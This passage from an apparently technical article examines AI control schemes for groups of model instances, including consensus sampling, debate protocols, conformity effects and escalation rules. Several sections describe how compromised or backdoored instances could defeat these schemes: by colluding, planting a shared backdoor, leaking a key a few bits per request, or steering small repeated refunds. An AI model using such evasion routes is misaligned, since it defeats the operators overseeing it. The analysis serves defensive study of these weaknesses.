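If the instances are identical, the system always accepts the first candidate, whatever the values of s and R. Its risk is p(U), the same as that of a single instance, so consensus sampling adds no safety. Kalai's talk covers the same case for two models, where the system can simply sample from them.

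Random sampling doesn't change this result. Suppose a model is equally likely to delete the backups or compress the files. Five instances would split three to two 62.5 percent of the time, and a consensus threshold of four would then refuse. Consensus sampling would always commit, because it compares the instances' distributions, which are identical here, instead of counting the actions they drew. It would delete the backups half the time. Small differences in server arithmetic would make the distributions slightly unequal, but the acceptance probability would stay close to 1.

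The method can help instances of one model only if their distributions differ and at least s of the instances are safe. Different contexts can create this difference, as in the example where one of three instances read a malicious web page. If all three had read the page, they might all favor deletion, and the system would commit to it. Kalai and colleagues suggest varying a model's system instructions to block different kinds of harmful output. An operator could also fine-tune copies separately so that their weights differ.

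None of these measures guarantees that enough distributions will be safe. To defeat consensus sampling with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. If all the instances share one set of weights, planting it once is enough, and fine-tuned copies may inherit it. Jailbreaks often work on many models at once, so Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against them. The correlated errors measured in instances of one model suggest that ordinary blind spots would also persist through many changes of prompt.

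When instances have different contexts, the system also cannot distinguish a compromised instance from a better-informed one. In the earlier example of a refund that had already gone out, suppose the four uninformed instances propose paying it with probability 0.95 and the informed one with probability 0.02. With s = 3, about 93 percent of commits would pay the customer twice. Kalai and colleagues accept this kind of loss because a lone "genius" could also be the malicious model. On a refund desk, however, a lone dissenter may more often be better informed than compromised.

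### A version that never refuses

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that consensus sampling refuses too often to be useful, and that malicious models can make its commits much less trustworthy. The example above shows how the second problem can arise. With s = 1, if the compromised instance gives compression a probability of zero, the system can never compress the files, so whenever it commits, it deletes the backups. The theorem still holds, because this happens in at most 2 percent of attempts.

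The proposed replacement, reliable consensus sampling, uses the same attempts but stores every rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If all R attempts fail, the system enters a "trace phase" instead of refusing. It selects up to s stored candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds the n − s largest probabilities that the n models give it (n is the same as k above), and it returns the candidate with the largest total.

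A variant in the appendix flips a coin after the last failed attempt to decide whether to refuse or enter the trace phase. Only this variant can refuse. In another extension, when someone later judges an output unsafe, the system finds the model that gave that output the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In simulations, about 90 percent of the models it identified this way were unsafe.

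Cui and colleagues claim that the main method's risk satisfies

q(U) ≤ R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

where μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe output. They treat the last term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks quickly as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the probability that ordinary consensus sampling refuses, and in their main experiment that happened 72 percent of the time. The guarantee therefore needs refusals to be extremely rare, while the case for the new method depends on refusals being common.

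This problem is hard to avoid because, as Kalai and colleagues prove, a rule that never refuses has a worst-case risk of at least 1/Z times the average risk of the safe models. A system that refuses 72 percent of the time after nine attempts has a Z of about 0.036. In the same situation, any rule that always answers could therefore have about 28 times the safe models' average risk, whereas consensus sampling has at most nine times that average.

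To test the method, Cui and colleagues built the safe distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They simulated the unsafe distributions by altering the safe ones, and repeated each experiment 8,000 times. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs in which the final output came from a safe model, so a refusal lowers it. The table also shows the share of runs in which the output came from an unsafe model, which we calculated as 100 percent minus the safe rate and the refusal rate.

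| Situation | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half of the models unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half of the models unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

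Reliable consensus sampling returned far more outputs from safe models than the original method did, and a larger share of its commits came from them. But it also returned outputs from unsafe models 1.6 to 2.2 times as often, because it answered when the original refused. That may be a good trade for a chatbot, but replacing refusals with commits could do much more harm when a joint action could destroy backups. These figures don't measure harm directly, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless output and a safe model can make a mistake.

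The disk example shows how the trace phase can fail. With R = 2, we calculate that the new method deletes the backups 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the original. The coin-flip variant deletes them 8.5 percent of the time and refuses 9.7 percent of the time. If the compromised instance raises its probability of deletion from 0.90 to 0.99, the new method's rate doubles to 25 percent, while the original's barely changes. The new method's rate rises because its final choice depends on the largest probability given to each candidate, and deletion's largest (0.99) now exceeds compression's (0.98). In Cui and colleagues' simulations, collusion also nearly doubled the share of the method's outputs that came from unsafe models, from 17.1 to 32.1 percent.

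Kalai and colleagues propose another way to refuse less often: multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L, so the operator knows how much weaker the guarantee becomes.

### From a theorem to a working system

Consensus sampling needs the exact probability that every instance gives to a candidate, including candidates that other instances wrote. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. Cui and colleagues propose asking each model to score the candidates instead. The theorem doesn't cover this version. A malicious model could give every harmful action the highest score, whereas its probabilities must add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues note that software can check this sum, and their analysis excludes models that misreport their probabilities.

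A function call's probability is also hard to calculate when agents reason before acting, because an instance can reach the same call through countless lines of reasoning, and the total probability is the sum over all of them. An operator could estimate this sum by running each instance many times, but a few dozen runs would be far too few to estimate a probability of one in a million.

The output distributions of two instances overlap less as outputs get longer. Suppose two safe instances differ only in how often they use an optional comma, one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Their overlap is 80 percent for a text with one such choice. If the choices are independent, it falls to 53 percent after ten and about 4 percent after a hundred. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model may stick to whatever style a text begins with, in which case the overlap would shrink more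 slowly. In their experiments, though, Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between models trained in the same way.

One remedy is to have a small, trusted model write the output using short hints from large models, so that all the final distributions stay close to the small model's. For joint actions, the operator could ask each instance to choose from a numbered list, which avoids differences in wording and makes the probabilities easy to read. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a study of attacks on training data, instead certifies that an attacker cannot make the system produce anything from a specified set of harmful outputs. It does not try to guarantee that the text stays the same, because one different token alters the probabilities of all later tokens. Its guarantee is easier to satisfy but requires someone to specify the harmful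 outputs.

Harm can also build up over many decisions. The theorem applies to one request at a time, so if safe instances each have a one-in-a-million risk and R is 10, the bound for 10,000 separate actions adds up to 10 percent. A more serious gap is that the harm may come from a series of actions, none of which is in the unsafe set. A compromised instance could favor a slightly generous refund for the same accomplice every day, and each payment might look reasonable to the other instances.

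Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee for every prompt and still reveal its training data to a user who sends a fixed series of prompts, each of which recovers another k bits. Consensus sampling has a similar limit of log₂(R + 1) bits per request. With R = 7, the limit is 3 bits, so a malicious minority might in principle leak a 128-bit encryption key in 43 requests.

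An operator could treat a whole plan as a single output, so that the unsafe set includes plans whose steps are harmful only in combination. But a plan is much longer than an action, so two safe instances may almost never write the same one, and the system would refuse nearly every time.

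## Does it help to let the instances talk before they decide?

Most of the voting rules so far assume that no instance has read another's reasoning. Suppose a customer sends a forged receipt with the wrong date, and each of five instances has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing the forgery. If they vote separately, a majority notices it only 16 percent of the time, but at least one instance notices it 83 percent of the time. If that instance can point out the date and the others check it, the group could catch about five times as many forgeries.

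Talking also makes the votes less independent. In the earlier example with 10 percent error rates, five independent instances all approve one invalid refund in 100,000. If they instead vote in turn, and the last three copy the first two whenever those two agree, all five approve one in 100. Their unanimous vote is then only as reliable as agreement between two independent instances.

Discussion helps if instances change their votes in response to evidence, but it can do harm if they change them because of how many instances disagree with them.

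### Passing and stable agreement

In a typical debate, every agent first answers alone. Then, in each round, the software sends each agent the others' answers and reasoning, and each agent replies with a revised answer. Many systems run a fixed number of rounds and then take a majority vote.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, show why a system should not simply stop at the first majority. In their example, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. After one more round of discussion, the first agent finds its mistake and changes its answer to 13, so the majority is now correct.

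Their protocol, Aegean, waits for an agreement to last:

1. One agent, the leader, sends out the task and collects first answers from a majority of the agents.
2. The leader sends these answers and the reasoning behind them to every agent, and each agent returns a revised answer.
3. An answer becomes the candidate if enough agents support it. The default consensus threshold is two out of three.
4. The leader returns the candidate once it has kept that support for a set number of consecutive rounds, called the stability horizon. If another answer takes over, the count starts again.

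With the default horizon of two rounds, the answer 13 would need to keep its majority for one more round. The leader doesn't wait for slow agents whose answers can no longer change the result. If the leader crashes, the other agents elect a new one.

On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85 percent with a horizon of one round and about 98 percent with two, three or four. The average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds with one round to 9.7 with four. In a separate test on olympiad problems, Ruan and colleagues varied how many of five models had to agree. Accuracy reached about 43 percent with three votes and stayed there with four and five, although requiring five took 26 percent longer than requiring three. In these tests, waiting for agreement to last was more useful than raising the required votes above a majority.

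Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that ran a fixed number of rounds and waited for every agent, and its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that system's. Both systems did much better than the best single model on hard problems. On the olympiad set, Aegean scored 47 percent, the fixed-round system 49.5 and the best single model 18. But the evaluation did not include a simple vote on the same models' first answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from talking.

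The paper also proves that the final answer is at least as good as the best first answer from some majority of the agents. The proof assumes that an agent reading several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To test this assumption, Ruan and colleagues let a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, exchange solutions with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1.

| Questions | Llama before | Llama after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
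|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% | 79% | 62% | 63% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3% | 54% | 70% | 72% |

Llama improved greatly and DeepSeek was rarely misled, which the paper cites as support for the assumption. But on AIME, Llama was right only 54 percent of the time after reading solutions from a model that was right 70 percent of the time, so it often failed to match the better solution. The assumption also fails in the paper's example, where the second agent reads the right answer, 13, and keeps its answer of 17. If the assumption always held, one exchange would be enough and the stability horizon would be unnecessary.

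Instances of one model have no stronger partner to learn from. In the one test that used copies of a single model, Qwen3-8B, going from three copies to seven raised accuracy on school mathematics from 88.3 to 90 percent and increased the running time by a third. In the same test, five copies of this small model scored 95.8 percent on AIME, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed group's 60 percent in the main experiment, so the test's figures may not be comparable with the others.

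### How strongly do instances follow a majority?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly a majority influences instances when there is no evidence to discuss. The figures here come from the preprint, not the final version published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Each group had up to 1,000 instances of one model, each starting with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". The software repeatedly picked one instance, showed it a list of all the others and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The instances had no memory of earlier turns and no instruction to agree.

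If N₊ instances support the first opinion and N₋ the second, the balance of opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. For nearly all the models, the probability that an instance chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the model's "majority force." The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align with each other. Suppose 30 of 50 instances support k, so m is 0.2. An instance then chooses k 50 percent of the time if β is 0, 60 percent if β is 1 and 77 percent if β is 3.

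When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. When it is between 1 and about ½ ln N, a majority forms but a few instances keep dissenting. Above that upper threshold, which is about 2 for 50 instances and 3.5 for 1,000, the whole group soon agrees. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size a group is unlikely to reach full agreement in a reasonable time.

| Model | Critical group size |
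|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The critical size generally rose with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. These are old models, but if the trend continues, newer ones may follow majorities even more readily. A group of five is far below every size in the table, so if its members can see each other's votes, they may become unanimous even when the model has no reason to prefer either action.

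Following the majority does no harm in this experiment, because neither letter is right. De Marzo told Dolan (2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*) that the setup is "deliberately minimal" and doesn't show that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. Using meaningless letters also mattered, because when the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels at random could not cancel the preference. An operator who asks instances to approve or reject a refund should check for a similar bias.

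Dolan also describes a follow-up by the same group, not yet peer-reviewed, that used questions with a right answer. It adapts Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often gave obviously wrong answers to match the rest of a group. Models had to judge, for example, which of two lines was as long as a third. They were always right when they answered alone, but began to choose the wrong line when the prompt reported that other participants had chosen it. They conformed more when the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when they were "kids" or "chatbots." The models gave up a right answer without hearing any argument against it, which is the opposite of what Ruan and colleagues' guarantee assumes.

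### Majorities that outlast a model's own preference

Most real decisions lie between these experiments, because the model has some preference of its own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions on topics such as energy and social justice. They added a term h for the model's bias toward the first position:

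P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

For example, suppose β is 3 and h is 0.4. In an evenly divided group, an instance chooses the first position 92 percent of the time. But if nearly all the others support the second position, it chooses the first only about 5 percent of the time. A large group can therefore stay at about 96 percent support for the second position, even though its members would choose that position only 8 percent of the time if the group were evenly divided.

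In one experiment, 50 instances of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification." When they started evenly split, they always settled on the first. When 70 percent started with the second, some runs settled on the first and others on the second. When 90 percent did, almost every run stayed with the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group settled on renewable energy from every starting split. The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on the position they were biased against in more than 60 percent of the pairs of positions for Gemma, about 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

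The researchers also tested the effect of adding agents that never changed their position. In one example, adding 35 of them to the 50 instances moved the group to the second position on gender, and the group stayed there after they were removed. Those 35 agents equalled 70 percent of the original group, although the abstract describes the number needed for such an attack as small. The first few proposals are probably a greater concern for an operator. If they happen to be wrong, or all come from instances that have read the same misleading document, later instances may repeat the error.

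In these studies, as in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), "misalignment" means that a group departs from its members' own preference, whether or not the choice is harmful. In Flint and colleagues' game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters but never sees the whole group. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

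They tested four models on 11 pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that a single agent already had, sometimes created one in a neutral model, and sometimes reversed one. Llama agents, for instance, initially favored "straight" over "gay," but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay." All four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his," but groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her," while groups from the other two settled on "his."

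Larger groups gave more predictable results. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The larger groups only followed the model's tendencies more closely, and their consistency isn't evidence of reliability because the game has no right answer. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

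How a group communicates can matter as much as its size, so this result need not contradict the finding that large groups have trouble agreeing. The instances in the *Science Advances* study read a list of everyone's opinions, and the list influenced them less as it grew longer. Flint and colleagues' agents responded to one partner at a time, and almost all their groups converged. Both studies differ from a real debate, in which agents exchange reasons, but Flint and colleagues found similar effects of group size when agents added short justifications.

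### When to stop talking and act

Instances that agree after a debate may have found the right answer or spread an error. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (ICML 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues use past debates to estimate which is more likely. After each round, their system either acts on the leading answer or continues the debate. If it still hasn't acted after the last round, it escalates the case to a human.

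The system first summarizes the debate so far. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the system averages these over the agents. The summary, called the state, consists of the highest average and its lead over the second highest. If the averages for three answers are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the state is (0.80, 0.65).

It then looks for past debates with known answers that were in a similar state after the same number of rounds. The share of these in which the leading answer was right is an estimate of how reliable the current answer is. To be cautious, the system calculates a lower bound:

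L = max_k [ q_k − b_k − √( ln(T·M/δ) / (2k) ) ]

Here q_k is the share of right answers among the k most similar debates, and b_k corrects for the fact that they are similar but not identical. The last term allows for chance in a limited sample. T is the maximum number of rounds, M is the number of values of k the system tries, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the bounds is too high. In the experiments, T was 4, δ was 0.03 and k could be 128, 256 or 512. If 95 percent of the 256 most similar debates ended with the right answer and b_k is 0.05, the bound is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.11 = 0.79.

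The operator sets a budget, which is the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. The budget has three parts:

budget = δ + α + ε

where ε allows for information lost in the summary and α is what remains. The system acts once L reaches 1 − α. With a budget of 0.31 and ε at 0.02, α is 0.26 and the threshold is 0.74, so the system would act in the example.

The proof that wrong actions stay within the budget assumes that past and new cases come from the same source, the state depends only on the debate so far, b_k is large enough, and the summary doesn't hide too much. The last assumption is very demanding. Among debates that look reliable according to the two numbers, none may be more than ε less likely to be right than the numbers suggest. But a debate in which the agents checked a calculation separately could end in the same state as one in which they copied a confident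 mistake. Wang and colleagues offer tests that can expose a poor summary but acknowledge that these can't prove a summary is good enough. The probability that an assumption fails adds to the risk.

They tested the method with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, which debated for up to four rounds. The table's second column shows how often the group's answer was wrong after the last round, and the last column shows wrong actions as a share of all questions.

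| Questions | Wrong after last round | Budget | System acts | Right when it acts | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
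| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

The system was more accurate when it acted than the group was overall, and on the first four sets its wrong actions used only 9 to 12 percent of the budget. But every budget is larger than the error rate in the second column, so the guarantee allows more wrong actions than the system would have taken by always acting after the last round. Budget use was low partly because the researchers used training data to set each budget so that wrong actions would use no more than a tenth of it. They describe the budgets for MuSR and GPQA as a sign of insufficient data, not as safe settings.

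A much stricter guarantee would need far more data. Even if all 512 similar debates had ended with the right answer and b_k were zero, the bound would be 0.92, so with these settings the system could never act on a budget below about 13 percent. For a budget of 1 percent, divided in about the same proportions as the 10 percent one, we calculate that it would need about 166,000 similar debates, all ending with the right answer.

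The method also refuses many right answers. Using the earlier formula for false refusals, we estimate that the group's final answer was right in roughly 60 to 90 percent of the cases that the system escalated. Wang and colleagues found that a simple threshold on the highest average probability did just as well when they adjusted it to act as often as their method. Across two such alternatives and four sets of questions, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points. They see the method's advantage as turning a stated budget into a threshold before the system is deployed.

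They also tried acting as soon as all three agents agreed. All three agreed on about 93 percent of the MuSR questions, but the group's final answers were wrong 34 percent of the time. The 93 percent figure is uncertain because some of the published figures for this rule conflict. On these questions, agreement after discussion was poor evidence that an answer was right, even though the agents had different weights.

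### Votes, shared drafts and judges

After a discussion, the agents can vote on separate answers, revise a shared draft until enough of them accept it, or leave the decision to a judge. *Voting or Consensus?*, the comparison of decision rules mentioned earlier, found that, compared with other rules, voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 percent and consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8 percent. Adding agents helped, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made results worse, as one would expect if agents increasingly copy each other.

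A judge can side with a minority that has better evidence, as the auditor model in Yang and colleagues' experiments often did. But the final decision then rests on one instance, which may share the others' blind spots. An operator can keep some of the benefits of both methods by recording every instance's vote before the discussion starts. If a three-to-two split becomes unanimous, the operator can check whether the discussion produced new evidence or the minority changed its votes without any.

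### Voters who know that the rule is unanimity

Instances may also change their votes because of the voting rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analyzed juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free. A strategic juror therefore votes as if everyone else has voted guilty, and those votes may outweigh the juror's own doubts.

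The same reasoning applies to the five refund instances if all of them must approve. Suppose one thinks a refund is invalid but the other four have approved it. The odds that it is valid are still 6,561 to 1 by the earlier calculation, so the doubtful instance should approve too if a false commit is 1,000 times as harmful as a false refusal. But if every instance reasons this way, approvals no longer contain any information. In the resulting Nash equilibrium, an instance that thinks a refund is invalid still approves it about 7 percent of the time.

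| Five instances, all must approve | False commits | False refusals | Total harm over 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each votes honestly | 0.001% | 41% | about 3,700 |
| Each votes strategically | 0.011% | 39% | about 3,600 |
| They share honest opinions first, then vote | 0.046% | 8.1% | about 1,200 |

Strategic voting makes false commits about 11 times as common. Adding voters does not help, because false commits rise toward 0.04 percent and false refusals toward 58 percent as the group grows without limit. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly concluded that when juries must be unanimous, a larger one can be more likely to convict an innocent person, whereas under other voting rules wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both disappear as the jury grows.

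Strategic voting need not hurt a group whose members want the same thing. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, showed that the best set of strategies for such a group is also an equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing strategy alone. In the table, strategic voting does slightly less total harm than honest voting because it withholds fewer refunds that should be made. Instances of one model with the same instructions have nearly the same goal, although instances working for different users may not.

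Discussion helps these voters much more. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that jurors with similar preferences have good reason to share their opinions honestly before they vote. If four refund instances favor approval and one does not, all five can see that the evidence is strong enough, and the fifth votes with the others. The unanimity rule then works like a threshold of four out of five, which is the best fixed threshold at this cost ratio. Every approved refund has a unanimous final vote, so only the opinions shared before the vote show how strong the evidence was.

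These calculations assume that the instances make independent errors and reason carefully about the rule. An operator can avoid the strategic problem by asking each instance only whether the refund is valid and having ordinary software count the answers against a threshold that the instances never see.

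## What should the system do when consensus fails?

A system that refuses still has to do something next. In the disk example, the most common proposal got two of five votes, short of the consensus threshold of three, so the system deletes nothing. The files are safe, but the disk is still filling up. If it will be full in six hours and the database then stops, refusing and doing nothing else means accepting the outage.

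Stopping midway through a task is often more dangerous than refusing to start it. Suppose the instances are moving a customer database to a new server and disagree about a damaged record when half the customers have moved. Refusing before the move would only have caused a delay, but refusing now may leave new orders on one server and old ones on the other. An operator can reduce this risk by continuing to use the old server until the new copy is complete, and by having the instances vote on the whole plan, including how to reverse it, before they start. The number of votes needed to commit may also need to change during the task. Under the earlier threshold rule, the refund instances needed four votes when a false commit was 1,000 times as harmful as a false refusal. If stopping midway makes a false refusal 100 times worse, the ratio falls to 10 and three votes are enough.

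Stopping can be unsafe, as driverless taxis showed when a power outage in San Francisco switched off traffic lights on December 20, 2025. Some Waymo cars stopped where they were, and Fortune (2025) described cars that had halted in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The outage also hit cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. Some of the stopped cars blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. The cars were all running the same driving system, and stopping had seemed the cautious choice, although they were not voting on a joint action.

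### Six responses to the disk split

| Response | On the server | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the current state | Leave every file alone | The disk may fill up |
| Draw more samples | Ask more instances for a proposal | Model calls, perhaps without agreement |
| Gather information | Check whether the old files have a backup | Delay |
| Ask the user | Ask how long the company must keep the files | The user's time, and a wait |
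| Escalate | Show an administrator all five proposals | The reviewer's time, and a wait |
| Take a reversible step | Compress the files older than 90 days | Less space freed than by deletion |

Drawing more samples helps if the instances disagreed by chance. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied how much chance affects coding agents, using two Llama models that had each attempted 522 software issues at least four times. The difficulty of the issue explained 53 percent of the variation in success, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue explained 42 percent. A second attempt therefore often has a real chance of succeeding, but it is hard to tell when. In a separate set of runs by seven newer models, software that predicted failure from an agent's work so far did not measurably improve on predictions based on the issue's difficulty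 and the model used. It mostly flagged hard issues, where a retry is less likely to succeed.

A system that keeps drawing new groups until one agrees also makes its threshold easier to meet by chance. If a model is equally likely to propose either of two actions, at least four of five instances will agree 38 percent of the time. With three separate groups, the chance that at least one reaches four votes is 76 percent. A single running count with a fixed limit, as in capped sequential voting, avoids this. For the disk, more instances would probably just add new ideas, so asking them to approve or reject one candidate may be more useful.

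Gathering information is worthwhile if it is expected to improve the decision by more than it costs. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to consult a critic, which in the main experiments is the same model with different instructions. If a consultation costs c, corrects a share ρ of mistakes and gains γ per correction, it is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake is above c/(ργ). For example, a consultation that costs 1 unit, corrects half of all mistakes and gains 20 units per correction is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake is above 10 percent.

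Their agent cannot observe that risk, so it consults the critic when the model's probability is spread over many actions or its two best actions are nearly tied. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 24.6 to 78.3 percent with about as many tokens as a standard agent used. The agent was also retrained on its successful runs, so the gain did not come from selective criticism alone. In the server case, checking whether the old files have a tested backup would help more than asking the same model for another opinion. If they do, the deletion can be reversed, and the three instances that favor some deletion may be enough to go ahead.

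A reversible step can give the system time for slower responses. All five instances might agree to compress the files older than 90 days for now, even though three would rather delete them, but the system should check this with a vote. It should also check the side effects, because compression needs room for the new copy before it can remove the old one. Enlarging the volume is harder to reverse, because many cloud services cannot shrink a volume and the company would keep paying for the extra space. With six hours left, the system could ask the administrator immediately and compress the files only if no answer arrives within four hours.

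### Similar reasons, opposite conclusions

The votes alone don't show which of these responses fits. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose also looking at the agents' reasons. They focus mainly on decisions that involve values, such as whether to remove an offensive post, where disagreement may be a lasting feature of the case rather than an error that voting should correct.

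Software converts each agent's explanation into a vector and calculates the average similarity between pairs. It then uses thresholds set by the operator to classify the reasons as similar or different and the conclusions as agreeing or not, which gives four states. The last two columns of the table come from the test described below.

| State | Reasons | Conclusions | Default response | Posts | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
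|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | Act automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | Act, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Conflict | Seek context or deliberate again | 382 | 0.751 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Conflict | Escalate to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

Other rules can override the defaults. The system sends any case to a human if the risk is high or the law requires it, and it can go ahead with the leading decision if the risk is low and escalation would be expensive.

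The argument for the last row is that agents who describe a case differently may have misunderstood it, so more context could help. If they describe it the same way and still reach opposite conclusions, more facts are unlikely to settle the matter. Wawer and Chudziak infer that such agents probably weigh the same considerations differently. For example, two moderators may agree that a post is a cruel political joke but disagree about whether the harm matters more than free expression, and a majority vote would hide that conflict.

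The test of the scheme used five agents with the same base model but different instructions, which emphasized harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The agents decided whether to keep or remove 600 posts, each of which several people had rated. The raters disagreed more about the posts that divided the agents, so the agents' disagreement was informative.

The evidence for separating the two kinds of disagreement is much weaker. Human disagreement was 0.782 in one and 0.751 in the other, and the reported significance test compares both of them together with the two kinds of agreement. The scheme was also only modestly good at finding the posts that people disagreed about most. Its F1 score was 0.548, and by our calculation, flagging every post would have scored 0.50. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of such posts that were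 flagged). People also disagreed far more about posts in the "act automatically" row than about those where the agents reached one conclusion for different reasons. There were only 24 such posts, but the result fits the earlier point that matching votes may be one judgment repeated.

For instances of one model, the inference about values is doubtful. The five agents had the same weights, so any difference in their values came from their instructions. Instances with identical instructions can still split, even though they share the same values. If a model is equally likely to keep or remove a post, five instances will fail to reach a unanimous decision 94 percent of the time, often after similar reasoning. Such a split shows that the decision is close for that model, which may be due to evenly balanced values, missing information, or an error in the last step of reasoning. The similarity score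 can also miss a small but crucial difference, as in the earlier test of roles.

An operator could investigate why the agents disagree by running each one several times. If the free-expression agent always keeps a post and the harm agent always removes it, their instructions conflict, and a human should decide which takes priority. If each agent's decision varies between runs, the disagreement is largely due to sampling. Wawer and Chudziak didn't repeat runs or test a group with identical instructions, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

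The disk example shows how the scheme could go wrong. All five instances might write that the disk is nearly full and that old files take up most of it, then propose different remedies. The scheme would treat this as a conflict of values, although the instances may disagree only because they don't know how long the company must keep its files.

### An unclear request or a hard one?

When a request is incomplete, the user may know the missing information. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tries to distinguish incomplete requests from those that are clear but difficult. An agent that reports only one confidence score may give the same low score to both, although asking the user helps only with the incomplete ones.

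In Matsnev's method, the agent first rates the request from 0 (only one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then proposes an action and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and task set. Half the requests were deliberately incomplete. A shopping request might lose its color and material, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere." An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version. The table gives the average F1 score for recognizing incomplete requests, calculated from each model's results. We added the last row for comparison.

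| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the context | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

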